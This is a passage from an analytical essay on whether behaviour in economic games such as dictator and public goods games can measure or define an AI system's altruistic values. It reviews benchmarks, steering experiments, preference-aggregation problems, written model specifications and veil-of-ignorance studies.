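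*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on behavioural tasks, some of which used game records from MobLab, an online platform for classroom experiments. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, ranked first at predicting individuals, but even the best model's forecasts of a person's next move in a repeated game were off by an average of 17.7 points on a 100-point scale. Centaur ranked 18th at predicting individuals but second at matching the spread of answers across a population. It reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation, while the leading general-purpose models reproduced between 53% and 70%.

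Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 behavioural records. The models' match with whole populations improved by 46–63%, but their predictions of individuals improved by only 4–12%. This resembles the human studies, where averages were often easier to predict than individuals.

A model can predict people well without adopting their values, because its training rewards it for predicting whatever a person did, kind or unkind. About a third of people in dictator games give nothing, so a perfect forecaster that divided money by imitating a randomly chosen person each time would give nothing to about a third of recipients, and half or more to another third. It would predict people accurately without having an altruism weight of its own. Asking a model what it would do differs from asking it what a participant would do, and the suggested prompt for Be.FM casts the model as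 a participant.

Huang and colleagues measure these abilities separately. In one task, the model plays for itself in a game won by whoever picks the number closest to two-thirds of the group's average. Centaur won 4% of its sessions, while the best general-purpose models won 17%. Imitating the other players works poorly in this game because the aim is to think one step ahead of them.

### Changing generosity from the inside

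A tendency that governs many decisions might be detectable inside the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for such a tendency in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal activity researchers can record. Playing the dictator game with no special instructions, the model gave away 46.4% of its money. A single word in the prompt describing the player as generous raised this to 49.1%, and one describing the player as selfish lowered it to 22.1%.

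The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into separate features, and selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. They then ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced some of these features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points when they replaced 328 features that are relatively active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Replacing a similar number of features linked to quick associations reduced giving by only 1 point.

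They used these features to build a steering vector, a fixed adjustment they could add to the model's activity in any task. The vector came only from the dictator game but also worked in other games. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% when they steered the model towards generosity, and fell to 2.8% when they steered it the other way. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply make the model name larger numbers.

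This is good evidence that one internal tendency influences several games, though "altruism" may be the wrong name for it. Steering towards generosity also made the model demand higher offers as the responder in an ultimatum game. A responder who cared about the proposer's earnings would accept low offers, because refusing leaves both players with less. The features may represent fair dealing, or the way a generous character behaves in an experiment. All the social tasks were economic games, so a model could behave consistently across them without being more helpful when booking a trip or fixing software.

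### From games to teamwork

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of models that play economic games on people's behalf, lists doubts about the games' external validity among its limitations. It cites the finding that people give less when they also have the option to take money.

Kumar and colleagues tested directly whether a model's play in the games predicts its work as an agent. After the 41 models played the six games, the researchers put copies of each model into four teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report. The teams passed their work along in sequence and drew on one shared computing budget. Another model scored the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness.

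The table shows whether more cooperative play was associated with better (+) or worse (−) reports, after adjusting for the model's size and ability-test scores.

| More cooperative play | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort where the laziest player sets everyone's reward | + | − | − |
| More money for the group's pot (public goods) | − | + | − |
| Taking less from a shared resource | + | − | unclear |
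| Taking less when players can punish each other | − | + | − |
| Giving more to prevent a shared loss | + | + | − |
| Taking less from a pool that pays for joint production | + | + | + |

The results of Kumar and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that cooperative profiles robustly predict how well a team performs. Across the 18 pairings of a game with a report score, cooperative play went with better reports in nine and worse ones in eight. Only the last game had a relationship in the same direction for all three scores, and which choice counts as cooperative in that game is debatable. Under the published rules, if all players take the same whole number of units, each must take at least six of the ten available for the group to succeed, so taking fewer helps only down to six.

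The precision of the estimates is also doubtful. The runs come from only 41 models, and the analysis uses 11 characteristics of each model to explain its reports. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so it treats repeated runs of one model almost as independent evidence. The two shared-resource games have large estimated effects on quality in opposite directions, which can happen when two measures are strongly correlated. Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the contrast to how models respond to the threat of punishment.

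Even a strong correlation here wouldn't settle the question about generosity, because a selfish model could also write a good report. All four teams drew on one budget, so the researchers could run a better test with the same experiment by checking whether models that take less in the shared-resource game also leave more of the budget for later teams.

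## Whether observed play should decide what an AI values

Suppose that play in a game showed exactly how much each person gives and helps elsewhere. An altruism weight fitted to that play would then accurately describe behaviour. Before using that weight to define an AI's values, a developer would still have to show that people endorse what they do, that a rule for spending one's own money makes sense for an agent that has none, and that there is a fair way to combine many people's weights into one.

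### From what people do to what they endorse

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow. The table applies his list to a made-up assistant that handles its user's donations.

| What the AI follows | What the assistant would give |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly the sum the user typed, even if they added a zero by mistake |
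| Expressed intentions | The sum the user evidently meant |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's past behaviour suggests they would give |
| Informed preferences | What the user would give if they knew what each charity achieves |
| Interests or well-being | Whatever is best for the user |
| Values | What the user ought to give, by their own or their society's moral beliefs |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover revealed preferences. Fitting an altruism weight to recorded play does the same. A developer who corrects for mistakes, for example by removing players who misunderstood a public goods game, moves towards informed preferences. Those preferences can still be selfish, because a player who understands the game perfectly may still want the other player's money.

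Gabriel gives several reasons why revealed preferences have no special authority, and the games supply examples. People sometimes want things at other people's expense. When List let dictators take up to $5 from another player, at least half took $4.50 or more. An agent that learned from them would take money too, even if the game predicted their conduct elsewhere well. People also come to accept what they are used to. A responder who has never had much may accept £1 out of £10, and an AI proposer that learns from this will keep offering £1 to the people who have least. Finally, choices provide little evidence about situations that people rarely face, such as emergencies.

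Gabriel concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because we can't infer what people ought to do from what they do. Somebody has to decide whose choices to record and whether to leave out the cruel and the dishonest, and they can't work that out from the recordings.

People's behaviour can fall short of their standards or exceed them. Two Tsimane villages gave similar gifts but had different opinions about the right gift. An agent that copied the gifts would be too generous by one village's standard and too stingy by the other's.

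*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences shouldn't be the target of alignment at all. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn or as circumstances change. On this view, a choice in a game is evidence of what someone cares about, but satisfying the choice itself is the wrong goal for training an agent.

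Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that models which give weight to other people's utility, such as those with an altruism weight, can't distinguish good social influences from oppressive ones. If a woman gives up her share of every meal because her family expects it, a model fitted to her choices will assign her a high altruism weight. The model may predict her next choice perfectly, but that doesn't justify her assistant continuing to give her share away.

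### Whose interest counts as "self"

An altruism weight compares a chooser's own money with other people's, but an AI assistant usually has no money of its own. Oliveira and colleagues solved this by giving their agent a balance, a salary and a penalty for running out of money. A developer who builds an assistant for the public has to choose whose money to treat as the assistant's own.

The choice changes what the weight means. Suppose the developer treats the 0.27 learned from Latino players as an exchange rate between pounds, which is more than the study establishes. At that rate, £10 would trade for about £37 (£10 ÷ 0.27).

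| Who counts as "self" | What the agent would do |
|---|---|
| The user | Earn the user £10 even if this costs strangers £36 |
| The company that sells the assistant | Earn the company £10 even if this costs the user £36 |
| The agent | Value each pound in its own account as much as £3.70 in the user's |
| Nobody | Make the same decisions as with any other positive weight |

The weight of 0.27, which belonged to the more generous of the two cultural agents in the donation task, produces a ruthless agent here. The agent in the donation task could only give or keep, so at worst a low weight led to few donations. An assistant that sells, bargains or shops for somebody can also do harm, and a weight learned from gifts permits any harm that brings a large enough gain. Many moral theories reject that trade-off. Gabriel describes rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total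 benefit, and thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent built to maximise a reward will respect them.

The last row follows from the arithmetic. If an agent with no stake of its own divides a hospital's budget between patients A and B, it values each option at w × (A's benefit + B's benefit). It ranks the options the same way whether the weight w is 0.08 or 0.27. Neither weight helps answer the hard question of whether to add up benefits in this way or give priority to the sicker patient.

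Consent is a problem even when the user is obviously the "self". If an assistant gives away £3 of the user's money because similar people usually do, the user has not agreed to the loss in the way that a dictator who chooses to give £3 has.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would start from the agent's role instead. An executor, for example, is expected to distribute an estate as the will directs, however generous or stingy they are. On their account, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard personal choices to the user and refuse to harm others directly. It should also avoid carrying preferences from one setting to another without good reason, which counts against applying a value for onions to decisions about money.

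The difficulty then is defining a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to do collectively. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also other people's goals and well-being. Recorded play can't answer that question, because the experimenter decided in advance who was in the game.

### From many people to one weight

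Suppose 60 players have a weight w of 0.2 and 40 have a w of 0.8, so the average is 0.44. In the four-player public goods game, a player contributes only if w is above one third. An agent with the average weight would therefore contribute everything, while an agent that followed the majority would contribute nothing. Both summaries of the players are accurate, so more data won't show which one to use.

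A training method can give some people more influence than others without anybody having decided that it should. In the cooking study, each player supplied one trace for every onion they delivered. The researchers describe no weighting of the traces, so quick players probably had more influence on the group's reward function than slow ones. Without weighting, a player who delivered 15 onions in the minute would have had three times as much influence as one who delivered five.

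Another problem is that adding up altruistic preferences counts some people's welfare more than once. The usual argument for adding is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the AI follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the theorem applies most naturally to "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare. Choices in a dictator game also express concern for others, so the recipient's welfare would count once in the recipient's own preferences and again in the giver's.

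For example, suppose Ann and Ben each value the other's money half as much as their own, neither cares about Cal, and Cal cares only about himself. In the total, a pound for Ann counts as 1.5, because Ben's concern for her adds 0.5, while a pound for Cal counts as only 1 because nobody else cares about him. An agent that maximised the total would therefore take £1 from Cal to give Ann 70p, since 0.70 × 1.5 is 1.05, which is more than the 1 lost by taking Cal's pound.

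Minorities can lose in the same way when a company trains a model on people's ratings of harmful content. If most raters don't notice insults to a particular group, a model that follows the majority will produce them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected or, where disagreement is severe, following whoever objects most strongly. Dictator-game data have the opposite bias, because the player with the power makes every recorded choice and the recipient has no say.

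A developer could train a separate agent for each cultural group, but would then have to decide which agent each user gets. By the rough estimate given earlier, if we paired Latino and White players at random, the White player would be more generous in about 38 out of 100 pairs. Assigning agents by ethnicity would still give the White player in those pairs the agent with the weight of 0.08 and the Latino player the one with 0.27.

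Everyone also belongs to several groups, so Oliveira and colleagues could have sorted the same 300 people by politics or gender instead of ethnicity. Their Latino participants were more likely than the White ones to be on the political left (54.6% against 42.6%) or right (24.5% against 16.3%), and much less likely to be in the centre. Men shared slightly more than women, so an agent that learned from the men would probably have been more generous than one that learned from the women. Few people would want an assistant to give less to charity because its user is a woman, and ethnicity seems no better a reason.

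### The case for learning by observation

One good reason for AI to learn from behaviour is that choices that involve a sacrifice can reveal more than talk. Klockmann and colleagues cite research in which people favoured socially desirable policies as long as somebody else bore the burden, such as having nuclear waste stored nearby. People also approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather not ride in one. A survey of values would record only the approval. An AI that followed only stated ideals might demand sacrifices that hardly anybody is prepared to make.

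Universal codes also tend to come from a narrow set of people. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which private industry had produced the largest share. Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation. "We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems," Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the cooking study, told the University of Washington. Observing behavior could include people whom drafting committees would not consult.

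Children also learn values from the people around them. Earlier research at the university inspired the cooking study. It found that 19-month-olds from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism than other children. Meltzoff, the psychologist on the team, says that children's values are more "caught" than "taught". An agent that learned this way could keep learning as its community changed, and its administrators could periodically check how much it valued sharing.

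It would be a mistake to dismiss all this because one cooking game was too simple. But the comparison with children also shows what the game lacks.

 

Meltzoff says parents act the way they want their children to act. They are setting an example, so they have already chosen conduct they endorse. The 300 players were trying to make soup, and nothing in the article suggests they meant to set an example for anyone. Adults also correct children and give them reasons, and children grow up and question what they learned.

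The argument that games are good evidence because choices cost players money has a similar weakness. The cost discourages empty talk, but it also brings in the player's self-interest. Someone who keeps £10 has shown that they want £10, which is poor evidence of what they think an AI should do when it has nothing to gain.

Oliveira and colleagues themselves raise a more serious worry, that an agent that learns from a group may also learn the group's stereotypes and prejudices, just as children pick up racial biases from watching adults. They suggest filters that monitor what the agent observes and does, and block anything discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the society's principles. They also warn that bad actors could use an agent that mimics a person's culture to win that person's trust.

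A filter meant to correct the recorded behaviour needs a standard from outside that behaviour. A developer who adopts this proposal therefore needs explicit principles, and uses the recordings only where those principles don't settle the question. Local law won't always supply a good standard either. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with each society's own principles of justice, but points out that oppressive practices can have wide support and that a global technology is hard to divide into national versions.

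Klockmann and colleagues favour explicit guidelines for a different reason. When people share the job of training an AI, it can learn a lower standard even if none of them is prejudiced.

### Written principles

The best-known explicit guidelines come from AI companies. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

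Under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The company doesn't want models to pursue the company's own idea of what benefits humanity, because that would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", according to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

Anyone can read such a document and object to a particular line, which is hardly possible with 2,958 traces of people carrying onions. The company can also check models against it, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for this. But writing a value down doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Lu and colleagues had the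 same difficulty on a small scale when they trained GPT-4o on a utility function and it behaved in ways the function didn't predict.

Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written "constitution". In its Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and Anthropic then trains it on the revisions. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues counted this as a step towards aligning AI with principles of good assistance instead of preferences, but they doubted that self-criticism could make models reason reliably about subtle moral questions.

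Principles are vaguer about amounts than an altruism weight is. "Care" doesn't determine whether an assistant should suggest giving 2% or 10% of a bonus to charity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are never in doubt, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A record of how people handled difficult cases could help, provided somebody judged who had handled them well.

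The public can read a company's principles without having helped choose them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that justice can't be reduced to a single objective function, which is an objection to relying on one altruism weight. It also argues that ethical principles written in a manual need to be backed by procedures, accountability and remedies.

### Public deliberation

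Gabriel describes a "democratic" approach in which people choose an AI's fundamental principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and may delegate the detailed rules. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that without collectively agreed principles, some people will simply impose their views on others.

Discussion lets people give reasons, hear from those affected and change their minds, none of which a player in an anonymous dictator game can do. But it is slow, and people with time to attend may differ from those without.

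Voting may not produce a stable answer either. Suppose three citizens rank three rules for dividing a fund:

- The first prefers equal shares, then shares according to need, then shares according to work.
- The second prefers need, then work, then equal shares.
- The third prefers work, then equal shares, then need.

Two of the three prefer equal shares to need, two prefer need to work, and two prefer work to equal shares. Whichever rule they adopt, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel cites theorems, building on Kenneth Arrow's work, which show that any method of consistently combining individual rankings violates some mild condition of reasonableness. Averaging altruism weights avoids such cycles, but only by assuming that people disagree about just one number.

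Large votes could also dilute responsibility, as shared training data did in the Frankfurt experiment. Klockmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and others in which people voted strategically to avoid casting the decisive vote for an unpopular result. Klockmann and colleagues leave open how a democracy could involve its citizens in designing AI without weakening their moral restraint in this way.

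### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

Games can also help people choose principles directly. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, asked players which rule an AI assistant should follow, instead of inferring a rule from how they played. The study used Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea of choosing rules without knowing one's own position.

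The researchers recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three bots. Some members had dense fields and others sparse ones (Google DeepMind, 2023). Participants chose between an assistant that helped the most disadvantaged players and one that collected as many trees as possible by helping players who already had good fields. Some participants chose before learning their own position and others afterwards.

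Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the assistant can add three trees to the poorest player's harvest or eight to the richest player's. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four players would gain 0.75 trees on average if the assistant helped the poorest player and two if it helped the richest. A selfish player who doesn't mind risk should therefore choose to have it help the richest.

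In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. An effect of that size would raise a rate of 30% to about 53%.

Weidinger and colleagues then tested whether people stood by their choices. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new position at random and asked if they would choose the same rule again. Some participants had benefited from a rule that helped the worst-off but would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of these participants kept the rule if they had chosen it behind the veil, without knowing their position, compared with 30% if they had known their position. Of the people behind the veil who had chosen the rule for the largest harvest and would now lose by it, only 29% kept it.

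This is much closer to endorsement than anything in the usual recordings, but the method has weaknesses. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B", the veil had no significant effect, so its effect may depend on words such as "disadvantaged". In another study, the veil made participants more likely to help the worst-off even though they knew the other players were bots. As with contributions to computer partners, they may have been following a norm without considering whether anyone would benefit.

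In the first study, attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51.2%. This suggests people weren't choosing just to protect themselves from getting a bad field. However, they explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been justifying choices they had made for other reasons.

Another limitation is that participants could choose only between two rules written by the researchers. Weidinger and colleagues told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they had tested one harvesting scenario, and that other applications and cultures might give different results. The Nautilus essay *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, written by members of the team, presents the work as a proof of concept for gathering people's considered views.

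Oliveira and colleagues could easily have added a similar check. Their players spent one round on the disadvantaged side of the kitchen, so the researchers could have asked them afterwards how often a chef on the easier side should share. Answers close to 16%, the proportion of onions that players took to the bridge, would have been some evidence that the players endorsed the learned value.

### What each use of game data requires

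How much these objections matter depends on what a developer or researcher does with the data.

| Use | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a learning method | Checking whether an agent picks up a difference between two groups of players | The groups played differently |
| Studying behaviour | Measuring how people play when they train an AI | The comparison isolates the cause |
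| Forecasting | Estimating what donors will give | Play predicts giving among those donors |
| Adjusting a narrow tool | Suggesting how friends might split a bill | Play predicts what they want, and they can easily overrule the suggestion |
| Setting a deployed system's aims | Deciding how much an assistant should weigh other people's interests | Play predicts conduct, people endorse that conduct, and there is a defensible choice of "self" and a fair way to combine people |

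The cooking study can work as a test of inverse reinforcement learning even if sharing onions doesn't measure generosity, because it only has to show that a reward function can pick up a difference in sharing.

A measure used to forecast behavior has to predict it accurately, but it needs no moral authority. Gabriel mentions researchers who used a measure of "social value orientation", roughly how much weight a person gives to others, to help self-driving cars anticipate other drivers. The measure serves this purpose if it helps predict whether a driver will make room for a car changing lanes, even if that driver's level of consideration isn't admirable.

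Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort. A tool that helps friends split a bill could also qualify. If it learns the wrong weight, the friends see a strange suggestion and ignore it.

Rao's suggestion that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there belongs in the last row. The model would apply the learned value in many tasks, often to people who never played the game and can't see how much weight the model gives it. The company could still use game data as evidence. If users' play differed sharply from the written principles, the company could show them the difference and ask which they want the model to follow.
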